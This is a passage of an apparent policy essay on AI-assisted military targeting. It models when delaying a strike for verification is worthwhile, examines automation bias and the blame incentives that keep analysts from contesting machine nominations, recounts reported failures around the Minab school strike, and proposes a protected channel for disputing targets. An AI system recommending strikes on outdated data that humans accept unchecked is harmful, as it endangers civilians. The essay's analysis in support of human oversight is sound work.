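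These procedures cover attacks near friendly troops. A cruise missile aimed at a building deep inside another country has no controller watching the target, so the best time to stop that attack is before launch. As on Toyota's line, stopping is less disruptive at some points than at others. Removing a building from tomorrow's list requires some replanning, but stopping after the aircraft has taken off may waste a whole flight.

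### When waiting is cheap and when it kills

Whether to wait for a check depends on how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a mistaken strike would kill 20 civilians, and a check would discover a mistake half the time. If *p* is the probability that the target is wrong, the check saves *p* × 0.5 × 20, or 10*p*, lives on average. Waiting does harm only if the target is genuine, so the average number of lives lost by waiting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *C* is the number that a delay would lose in that case. The check is worth making when 10*p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

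The table shows how this applies to three targets, and all the figures are invented. The assumptions are that a genuine building or vehicle would help the enemy kill five people if it escaped attack, and that four troops under fire would die if help were delayed.

| Target | Cost of delay if the target is genuine (*C*) | Wait if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| A building, with a 2 percent chance that the enemy leaves before tomorrow | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 lives | 1 percent |
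| A vehicle, with a 60 percent chance of escape | 0.6 × 5 = 3 lives | 23 percent |
| A position firing at friendly troops | 4 lives | 29 percent |

For the building, almost any serious doubt is enough to justify delaying the strike. A one-in-fifty chance of a wrong address would have justified a day's wait, so the analyst who questioned the Belgrade target didn't need to know it was an embassy. The other two thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. A truck bomb on its way to a market would kill far more than five people if it escaped, while a courier's escape might lead to no deaths. The calculation also leaves out the legal duty to cancel an attack once the target is plainly not military.

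If a drone can keep a moving vehicle in view, the chance of losing the target may be closer to 5 percent than 60. *C* then falls to 0.25 lives and the threshold to about 2 percent, nearly as low as for the building. At Uruzgan and in Kabul, the Americans followed vehicles for hours, so they had time for a check, at least until they believed an attack was close.

The case for an immediate strike is strongest when troops are under fire, but people can be wrong about the danger as well as the target. At Kunduz, the convoy the major wanted to protect was not under fire, so *C* was in fact close to zero. Asking who is being shot at and who can confirm it takes seconds, and the answer may show there is time to check the target as well.

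### If nobody answers

Under Toyota's rule, an unanswered objection would stop a strike. Pilots already work under a similar rule. In its stricter types of control, *JP 3-09.3* requires a crew to get the controller's clearance for each attack, so the crew can't release a weapon if the controller is silent. In the loosest type, one clearance covers repeated attacks while it remains in effect, so the crew can continue without hearing from the controller again.

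Some airmen think the strict version, in which a second person must approve the strike, is already too common. Brady (2020), a US major, describes a crew in the war against Islamic State who had found a legitimate target with no friendly troops nearby. They still had to wait for clearance by satellite radio from people hundreds of kilometers away. Brady calls this a misuse of procedures designed for close air support. The objection is fair if the controller's only purpose is to prevent attacks on friendly troops. But the second person may also notice that the crew has the wrong building, which can happen whether or not friendly troops are nearby.

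For fixed targets without an urgent threat, the rule would be manageable even in a large campaign. At the Iran war's average of 340 strikes a day, objections to one target in twenty would put 17 targets on hold. If each took one person four hours to check, nine people on eight-hour shifts could do the work, and the other 323 strikes could go ahead. The burden would grow if analysts objected to everything, or if an overworked reviewer left objections unanswered for days. A commander could still release a target by answering the objection. The design of a protected channel would need to address how to guarantee that answer.

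For a moving target, the rule is tolerable while a sensor can follow the target and nobody has reason to expect an attack within minutes. Once either condition fails, a missed message could let a bomber through, so a named person would have to decide.

It is not acceptable as a general rule when troops are under fire, because a broken radio or a sleeping reviewer could get them killed. US doctrine makes a similar exception for no-fire areas, where commanders normally prohibit attacks. If an enemy inside one attacks friendly forces, their commander may respond with the minimum force necessary, but only when they need immediate protection. Anyone on the frequency could still call an abort. The exception would be easy to invoke by mistake, since a precautionary request like the one at Uruzgan can reach aircrews as a report of troops in contact.

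## The cost of overriding a machine's recommendation

A commander who thought only about saving lives would delay a strike on a fixed building over almost any serious doubt. But the analyst who has the doubt may also worry about what happens to analysts who hold up strikes. Software that nominates targets can add to this worry, because a machine's recommendation is harder to argue with than a colleague's and gives anyone who accepts it an excuse if the strike goes wrong.

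### Arguing with a program

Suppose a colleague nominates a building as a militia headquarters. An analyst who doubts it can ask how the colleague knows, and may learn that the evidence is one intercepted call from last spring. The colleague may hesitate, admit to being unsure or withdraw the nomination, all without the analyst having to show what the building is.

Suppose software nominates the same building with a score of 92. The score may combine thousands of signals in a way that nobody in the targeting cell can reconstruct. The analyst may not know whether it means that 92 of 100 such nominations are right, or only that this building resembles past targets more closely than most do. If the imagery is seven years old, the score may fit the building as it was then. But a number looks more objective than a hunch, so the analyst has to justify delaying the attack without anyone having to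 justify carrying it out.

The nomination may also arrive with a plan attached. Maven, the main American system, can suggest which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions, according to Klare. An analyst who questions the choice of building then delays a plan that is already drawn up. The delay also looks longer when the other steps are fast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, as saying that AI tools can reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. A two-hour wait for a new satellite image could then become the slowest step.

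Some newer programs can answer questions about their results. Palantir says that users of MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors, can ask for clarification in plain language, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). This helps if the answer leads the analyst to the original image or its date. But the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that the models behind such tools can generate false analysis that sounds persuasive. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can even increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

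A system with a good record is harder to contest. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right, which is usually sensible but leaves them unprepared when it is wrong.

### A formula for self-protection

An analyst who cares only about avoiding blame has to compare two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the analyst's estimate of the probability that a nomination is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for accepting a wrong nomination, and *O* the blame for rejecting a right one. Accepting brings an expected blame of *p* × *A*, and rejecting brings (1 − *p*) × *O*. Rejecting is the safer choice for the analyst when

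*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or *p* > *O* / (*A* + *O*).

As a hypothetical example, if *O* is 4 and *A* is 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent. An analyst who thinks a nomination is 70 percent likely to be wrong would still let it through. If *O* is 1 and *A* is 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and the same analyst would object on the same evidence.

A high threshold could let very unreliable nominations through. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. These figures are old, and a mislabeled object doesn't always become a target. But even if 70 percent of labels were wrong, an analyst with an 80 percent threshold would not dispute one without further reason for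 doubt.

Asking for a check should attract less blame than rejecting a target outright, so *O* would be smaller than 4. But a self-protecting analyst would ask at the 1 percent threshold worked out earlier for a fixed building only if an unnecessary check drew about a hundredth of the blame that accepting a wrong target does. A commander who shows irritation at every request has probably already pushed the blame for unnecessary checks above that level.

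*A* also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake and traces it to the analyst. Suppose the blame for a mistake is 4 when this happens, but it happens for only one mistake in sixteen. The average blame is then 0.25, and with *O* at 1 the threshold is 1/1.25, which is 80 percent again. Severe penalties for bad strikes therefore do little to encourage objections if nobody investigates them.

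Software probably lowers *A*, the penalty an analyst faces for accepting a bad nomination, because the analyst can point out that the system recommended it and that everyone else accepted it too. It may raise *O*, the penalty for rejecting a good one, because the analyst has overruled a system the commander trusts. Neither effect is certain. After a well-known software failure, for example, an analyst who distrusted the next nomination might look prudent even if the target turned out to be genuine.

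People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, according to psychological research that Kahn and colleagues summarize. Even with the same software and evidence, the effect on an analyst depends on the procedure. If a target needs an analyst's approval to go forward, approval is an action, and the tendency favors caution. If every nomination goes forward unless somebody removes it, letting one pass feels like doing nothing, which makes silence safer for the analyst.

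Governments influence *A* by how they describe their mistakes. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points out that the United States called the Kunduz hospital strike a "tragic incident" and the Kabul drone strike a "tragic mistake". Crootof (2026) expects a similar phrase for the Minab school. Commanders still reprimanded several people over Kunduz, but the next analyst might conclude from such language that no individual would be blamed for a wrongly accepted target.

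The formula leaves out conscience. V, the Israeli sergeant who kept warning about Hamas's drills, evidently did not make this calculation, and neither did the lieutenant who withheld information about the Fatah building. The formula is more useful for predicting what an ordinary staff will do over hundreds of target nominations, when most doubts are mild and everyone is tired.

### What people do with wrong advice

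Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers accept a machine's mistakes more readily than civilians do. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to complete an online aircraft-identification task, and 236 did. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

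Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wingtip shape and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

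In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the public changed their answers to follow wrong advice from the algorithm in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that, in trials with wrong advice, 18.2 percent of the public's answers and 8.3 percent of the cadets' would follow it.

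The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, but whether it was an algorithm or a human made a negligible difference. Neither factor significantly affected the young civilians. In the full sample of 9,000, both had significant effects, and people were especially likely to switch for a well-tested adviser. The results are therefore some evidence that a machine's advice carries special authority with the general public, but little evidence that it does with these cadets.

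Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they acknowledge their study can't prove it. Horowitz and Kahn had found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding, rather than simply declining as people learned about AI. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, so they may have been past the beginner stage.

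Other explanations are possible. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but probably not perfectly. The surveys were also three years apart, and exposure to AI tools grew a great deal in that time.

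In the same experiment, distrust of the algorithm appears to have been more common than trust. By the researchers' count, the public rejected its correct advice in about 45 percent of trials and the cadets in 44 percent. This behavior, which they call algorithm aversion, was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That would imply that officers are more likely to ignore a good nomination than to accept a bad one.

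That conclusion is probably too strong. The study counted participants as following correct advice only if they switched to it, and judging from the totals, the 44 percent appears to include cadets whose first answer was already right. If it did not, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, since the algorithm was correct in roughly half the trials. Kahn and colleagues note that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine.

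The attitude questions are clearer evidence of skepticism. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets the majority of those taking a side disagreed, by a margin of 6.9 points. Distrust can also come from experience. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged.

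Ignoring correct output from a machine can also kill people, as it did on the *Vincennes*. A rule that simply encouraged analysts to reject machine nominations could therefore make some decisions worse. Analysts need to know when the system they use tends to fail, for instance when imagery is old or a building has changed use.

The experiment measured what people believed, while the formula concerns what they are willing to say. No participant had a commander waiting for an answer or risked a bad performance report. A cadet who correctly spots a machine's mistake in a survey might still approve the target in an operations room. The cadets could also see the picture and knew which three features to check, whereas an analyst may have only a summary that repeats the system's mistake.

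### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli army used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said that people who reviewed Lavender's recommendations had only seconds to decide on each strike. If that was true, a reviewer could have read a name and perhaps a score, but could hardly have gathered evidence that either was wrong.

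Kahn and colleagues believe this account was probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected how confident Israeli commanders had to be in a target under their rules of engagement. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets. Both descriptions could be accurate, since commanders who accept lower confidence will also ask for less corroboration.

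The dispute matters because the two accounts imply different remedies. Reviewers needed more time if they were rushed, but more time might have changed very little if commanders had accepted a certain rate of error. Suppose commanders approve a system whose nominations are right 90 percent of the time. A reviewer with no further evidence sees the same 10 percent risk of error in each nomination. That risk is below both the 20 percent and the 80 percent thresholds, so the reviewer never objects, and about 100 wrong nominations in every 1,000 go through.

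Extra minutes would help only if the reviewer could use them to learn something about the individual, such as whether a phone had changed hands. That information would raise *p* for some people and lower it for others. Without it, the reviewer can only argue that 90 percent isn't good enough, which is an objection to the commander's policy.

Defenders of these systems could reasonably reply that human nominations also contain mistakes, but that defense requires comparing the two, and the evidence so far is not reassuring. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Those were early versions of the technology, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

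### The school at Minab

In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon would not publish its report on the Minab strike until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Accounts of the software's role do not fully agree. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say the school was among them. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. All these accounts could be true, since a program may recommend a school that people have left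 listed in a database as a naval facility for years.

The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's fullest account, which appeared in September. Officials involved in the inquiry described outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

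Wood and colleagues argue that critics should name the system they mean instead of blaming "AI". Their advice is useful here because at least four systems were involved. One was a 1980s target database that still depends heavily on manual updates. A separate intelligence tool held an analyst's correction. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings about old information. Maven helped turn the data into targets.

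The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN, describes some of the missed signs. Together with The Decoder and Erfan, it gives this sequence:

| When | Chance to notice the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | Satellite images show a fence and a separate school entrance | The target database stays the same |
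| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings | The target database stays the same |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in an intelligence tool | The tool has no link to the target database |
| Before the strike | The target-development platform displays warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypass them, according to CNN's sources |
| Before the strike | Commanders can ask an intelligence agency to vet the target | Whether anyone asked is unclear |
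| Before the strike | Civilian-harm staff can review the site | None of them does |

None of these accounts identifies anyone who objected to the target in 2026. The 2019 analyst had done the hardest part by noticing that the building had changed, but was only correcting a record, years before the strike. Someone had to transfer the note from one system to the other before it could serve as an objection.

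Reviewers could have found the same evidence again. According to Semafor, specialists can compare satellite images for changes, though it is unclear whether anyone requested such a review. The civilian-harm teams could have asked for one. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these teams helped verify that targets were military sites, and that Hegseth had cut them by 90 percent. According to Erfan, the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. One person could not have examined a thousand targets, but could have asked which targets near schools had recent imagery.

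Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* relays CNN's report that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead. Commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

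If these reports are right, commanders at Minab overrode a machine's warnings. Automation bias alone would not explain that, because people who trust whatever appears on a screen would have trusted the warnings too. Accepting Maven's recommendations and bypassing the warnings both kept the target list on schedule. In terms of the formula, commanders faced immediate blame from their superiors for a late list but might never be blamed for a wrong target.

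The warnings also seem to have concerned many targets in Iran, not the school in particular. An alert that applies to much of a target list is easy to dismiss, because any one target with old data is still probably genuine. An officer who wanted to act on the warnings would have had to delay a large part of the opening attack, unless someone separated the buildings that could wait from the missile launchers that had to be struck immediately.

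The aftermath has given analysts little reason to expect more blame for accepting a bad target than for objecting. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week. The third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources disputed that explanation and said the two could have run at the same time.

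According to one of those sources, leaders did not want to repeat the events of the previous year. A DIA assessment that year had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders. Its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The DIA also oversees the target database, so an analyst there who found a bad target would have had to consider how Hegseth and the White House had reacted to the agency's last unwelcome finding.

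Pressure for accountability is stronger outside the Pentagon. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". But an analyst's immediate superiors control the analyst's next assignment and promotion, so their reaction probably matters more to the analyst than a UN report.

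Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Erfan. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks could make it easier for an analyst to object, because the analyst could cite a flag from the system instead of a hunch. They could also find a note like the one from 2019, provided that someone connects them to the right databases.

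An automated check would not prevent commanders from bypassing the flags, as they reportedly did in February. It could also encourage errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The staff who expected Maven to flag the old data on Minab may have made this kind of error. An analyst who doubts a target that has passed the check would have to explain why both the nomination and the check are wrong.

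## Proposed protected channels for contesting machine-nominated targets

An analyst who doubts a machine-nominated target needs someone who is required to answer before the attack, and some assurance that asking won't damage the analyst's career. A protected channel would provide both and keep a record. The US government already has official routes for dissent, but they usually take weeks or months. Researchers and legislators proposed many new controls on military AI in 2025 and 2026, but few deal with an analyst who wants to contest a particular target.

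### Official routes for dissent

The State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats object to foreign policy in writing. In the early 1970s, the chair of the Open Forum, a group of department employees, complained that the rules on dissent did not require anyone to act on it. The department officially created the channel in April 1972 and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for the messages (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). That office has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to give a substantive reply (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

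If an analyst had contested a target on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an answer that took thirty working days, or six weeks, could have arrived after US forces had struck 13,000 other targets.

The 1998 edition of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* made it a disciplinary offense to retaliate against people who used the Dissent Channel or to reveal their identity to unauthorized people. This secrecy protects dissenters but makes it hard to tell how often their messages change policy. Judging from the few public messages, the Congressional Research Service concluded that dissent messages may rarely affect policy. It cites a 1971 telegram in which Archer Blood, the consul general in East Pakistan, and 20 of his staff condemned American silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. A contributor to *The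 Foreign Service Journal* (2021) wrote that every message received a substantive reply and that some had led to a change in policy. The public messages may make the channel look less effective than it is, since dissenters who succeed have less reason to leak.

The channel still existed in January 2026, when a State Department rule exempted messages sent through it from a review that covers employees' other statements. But it accepts only questions of policy, so a doubt about whether one building is a school would not qualify. One critic quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) took this limit as a sign that the department undervalues its people.

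The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a procedure better suited to disputes about facts. An employee or contractor can submit a differing professional opinion about an established agency position. A panel of three, including one person the objector proposes, examines it, and a senior manager then decides. The objector can appeal, and agency rules forbid retaliation. The process takes months. In 2014 the agency rejected an inspector's argument that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California should shut down until its operator had resolved doubts about earthquakes, but it gave the inspector a reasoned written decision. A presidential order of May 2025 began a broad reorganization of the agency, which may change these arrangements.

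Intelligence analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure to an ombudsman. A 2004 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to have someone who can counsel its analysts, arbitrate disputes and start inquiries. Other intelligence agencies have similar posts. The ombudsman can recommend changes but can't order them. In January 2021, two months after the presidential election, the ombudsman reported to the Senate on disputes over the analysis of foreign interference in the vote. In August 2025 the director announced that her office would lose more than 40 percent of its staff, a cut that may have weakened the ombudsman's post.

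Section 1034 of Title 10, the military whistleblower law, protects service members who tell Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger to the public. If a superior retaliates, an inspector general investigates and is supposed to report within 180 days or explain the delay. The law therefore helps someone whose career has already suffered, but does not require anyone to examine a target. Analysts at US Central Command complained in 2015 that superiors had distorted their assessments of the war against Islamic State. The Pentagon's inspector general did not report until early 2017, and did not find deliberate falsification.

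Section 1034 remained in force in 2026, but Hegseth told senior commanders in September 2025 that he was overhauling the inspector general process and would end anonymous complaints. Separate laws protect civilian employees, intelligence staff and contractors. At Uruzgan, the chief screener worked for a contractor and her analysts were enlisted, so they would have had to rely on different laws for protection when typing the same warning about a child.

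POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a watchdog group's review of dissent channels at six federal agencies, found that many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some users reported no retaliation. It found few public cases in which a channel had changed a policy. POGO also notes that some agencies only provide a way to report a disagreement, while others have a procedure to resolve it. An analyst who doubts a target needs the disagreement resolved, because recording it does not protect the people at the target.

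### What researchers and legislators have proposed

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by the Georgetown research center CSET, recommends that military units appoint responsible-AI officers, much as they appoint weapons-safety officers. These officers would teach colleagues about the software, document its failures and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. An analyst could ask one whether a system performs badly on old imagery. But the proposal does not make the officer responsible for settling a dispute about a particular nomination, and the officer would belong to the unit that wants to attack the target.

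*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes holding one named person accountable for each attack in which AI helped generate the target. It also recommends that people review every machine nomination at each stage and that the software keep readable records of its reasoning. Those records could help an analyst explain a doubt, but the memo does not propose a channel for raising it.

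Of the several military AI bills that U.S. senators introduced in May and June 2026, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* offers dissenters the most protection. It would let anyone who develops, operates or uses military AI report concerns to oversight officials confidentially, and in some cases anonymously. The Pentagon would need procedures to investigate and respond, but the bill sets no deadline and does not put a strike on hold.

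Confidentiality under Schiff's bill also "shall not extend to significant misconduct". The wording leaves unclear whether this means misconduct by the person reporting or the misconduct they report. Under the second reading, an analyst who reports evidence of an unlawful strike might not be guaranteed confidentiality. Another clause allows but does not require tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge a recommendation.

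U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would give the accountable decision-maker the authority and practical ability to pause or override the software. It also calls for procedures for "elevating uncertainty" to further human review. These provisions would help a commander who has doubts, but not an analyst who disagrees with a confident commander. The bill sets no deadline for answering an analyst, though it would require a contractor to report the theft of an AI model within 72 hours.

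A bipartisan House bill would instead require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Commanders would need that second source even if nobody objected, which is a considerable advantage over relying on an analyst to speak up. But the rule would also have to specify how recent the source must be, because a source that does not use AI can still be outdated, like the old database that listed the Minab school as a military site.

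Some of these ideas could become law through the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate version would train personnel to question, override or disengage military AI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to software used for target development (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

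The Pentagon could also act without waiting for Congress. Liang reports that President Trump ordered it in June to rewrite its autonomous-weapons directive, and the new version could include a channel for analysts.

Human Rights Watch's work on military AI focuses mainly on human control. Its briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on more than a decade of research into what happens when people lose meaningful control over the use of force. Dissent cannot work without human control, but a person with the final say can still ignore an analyst's objections. Just Security finds that the Senate bills do not specify how much time, information and independence people need for their involvement to be an effective safeguard.

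Together, the bills and research papers propose training people to question software, recording its failures and protecting some of those who report them. None of the proposals would guarantee that an analyst who questions a particular target gets an answer before the strike.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection. To judge whether analysts can dissent, it would be especially useful to know how many machine nominations they contested during the Iran campaign and how many of those challenges got an answer before the strike.

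### Designing a channel for one target

The channel should be open to people outside the targeting cell, including contractors. If software nominates a walled building as a naval headquarters and an analyst elsewhere remembers seeing a playground there, the channel has to get that information to someone who can check it. The analyst who questioned the Belgrade target had no part in choosing it, and the one who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them in a separate intelligence tool.

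The military could open the channel to more people without showing them a secret target list. An outside analyst could attach a warning to a location, and the warning would appear whenever a person or program nominated a target there. The warning would have to stay until a named person resolved it, because the next nomination might come seven years later.

**Reason codes and free text.** A code such as "old imagery", "wrong location" or "possible protected site" takes seconds to select. It can route the contest to the right specialist and let auditors count recurring problems. But a list can't cover every mistake, and "possible protected site" gives the reviewer about as little information as "possible COMAIR" gave on the *Vincennes*. The form should also ask for one sentence stating the evidence and the check that would resolve the question. In this case, the analyst might write, "I saw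 playground markings in a 2018 image. Compare it with a current one." Software could add the image automatically. The reviewer should see the analyst's own words, because the reports of children at Uruzgan changed as people relayed them.

A reviewer may need to ask the analyst where the playground was, so a fully anonymous challenge could fail because one detail is missing. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small team if only one member studies that town. The reviewer could instead know the analyst's name but withhold it from the commander and from whoever writes the analyst's performance report. A separate anonymous route would still be useful for reporting that a supervisor discourages challenges, because an investigator can look for a pattern without knowing who complained.

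The reviewer who decides whether a target is wrong should not depend on the strike commander for promotion, and could work at another headquarters under a different superior. Independence is not enough, as the Dutch red-card holders found when they had to rely on American estimates for Hawija. The reviewer also needs access to recent imagery and to the sources behind the nomination. A reviewer who can see only the machine's summary will probably reach the same conclusion as the machine.

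The reviewer might have four hours to answer an objection to a building planned for tomorrow's list, and ten minutes for a vehicle that a drone can keep in view. If the objection is still unanswered by the deadline, the building should stay off the list, as with other unanswered objections, while a named officer decides about the vehicle. A senior commander could release the building earlier by signing a short explanation of why the attack can't wait. A form is too slow once troops are under fire or an attack has begun, so people would still need the authority to stop an attack by radio.

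An answer should also do more than acknowledge the message. Over Kunduz, "Copy" was accepted as an answer. For the suspected school, the reviewer would have to record which satellite image settled the question and when it was taken.

Auditors would need a record of the original nomination, the objection, the answer, the evidence and the time of each, as well as what the strike hit. If civilians died after a commander overruled an objection, the record would show who had known about it. This would raise the blame formula's expected blame for accepting a bad target. An inspector general should hold a copy that the strike commander cannot edit.

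**Reprisal.** Existing whistleblower law is poorly suited to ordinary doubts about a target. The analyst who remembers the playground isn't alleging lawbreaking or gross mismanagement, and may turn out to be wrong. A new rule should therefore protect any contest filed in good faith, whether or not the reviewer agrees with it. The rule should also keep the number of contests out of performance reports and let an outside official review any transfer that follows a contest. Even this rule would not protect a reviewer from a defense secretary determined to replace independent advisers, as the removals of military lawyers showed.

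### An illustrative day

A reviewer's workload depends on how many targets the software nominates and how often analysts contest them. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets in a day, 10 of them wrong. If analysts contest 60 percent of the wrong nominations and 5 percent of the right ones, they will raise an average of 10.5 challenges (6 + 4.5), of which 57 percent are justified. At 30 minutes each, a reviewer needs 5.25 hours to handle them.

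The other cases in the table change one or two of these assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Wrong nominations contested | Right nominations contested | Contests that are justified | Reviewer-hours | Wrong nominations nobody contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nominations, as above | 6 | 4.5 | 57% | 5.25 | 4 |
| 1,000 nominations | 60 | 45 | 57% | 52.5 | 40 |
| 100 nominations, with analysts contesting 20% of the right ones | 6 | 18 | 25% | 12 | 4 |
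| 100 nominations, only 2 of them wrong | 1.2 | 4.9 | 20% | 3.05 | 0.8 |
| 100 nominations, with fearful analysts contesting 10% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones | 1 | 0.9 | 53% | 0.95 | 9 |

Reviewing 1,000 nominations would take 52.5 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts. The Iran campaign averaged 340 strikes a day. With one nomination per strike, review would take about 18 hours a day and require three reviewers, whom an armed force able to strike hundreds of targets a day could assign.

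Half an hour is an optimistic assumption, though. It may be enough to compare the playground image with a newer one already on file, but not to obtain a new image or find someone who knows the town. At four hours per contest, the 1,000 nominations would require 420 hours of review, or about 53 people. A sensible channel would settle easy contests quickly and reserve longer checks for the rest.

Contests would also arrive unevenly. If half of the 105 contests came in during one hour, seven reviewers settling 14 an hour would need almost four hours to clear them. The last target in the queue could miss its deadline even though the channel had enough staff for the whole day. Submitting nominations earlier would help more than asking reviewers to rush.

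The channel would miss some mistakes. In the first case, nobody contests four of the ten mistakes, and a reviewer may fail to confirm some of the other six. If the reviewer confirms half of those six, the channel stops three wrong attacks and lets seven through. Analysts might also catch far fewer than 60 percent of mistakes. They had little chance of recognizing the school at Minab from the outdated target record alone, so the channel depends on being open to people with other information.

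### Objections

Contests will delay some attacks, and commanders will object. In the first case, the channel delays attacks on only 4.5 of the 90 genuine targets, mostly by half an hour plus any wait for a reviewer. That does little harm when the target is a building, and the channel could use shorter time limits for anything likely to move. The title of Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), a report on a September hearing in Washington, describes the opposite danger. If people can't verify nominations as fast as software produces them, some attacks have to wait for the check.

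Analysts could also flood the channel, either from excessive caution or because they oppose the war. If they contested a fifth of the correct nominations, the workload would more than double, and at 1,000 nominations it would reach 120 hours, or 15 reviewers. Requiring a sentence of evidence would discourage unsupported contests. Reviewers could also merge duplicates and first review contests involving possible schools and hospitals. A daily limit on contests would be a poor remedy, because an analyst might save their last contest for a stronger case and let a wrong target through.

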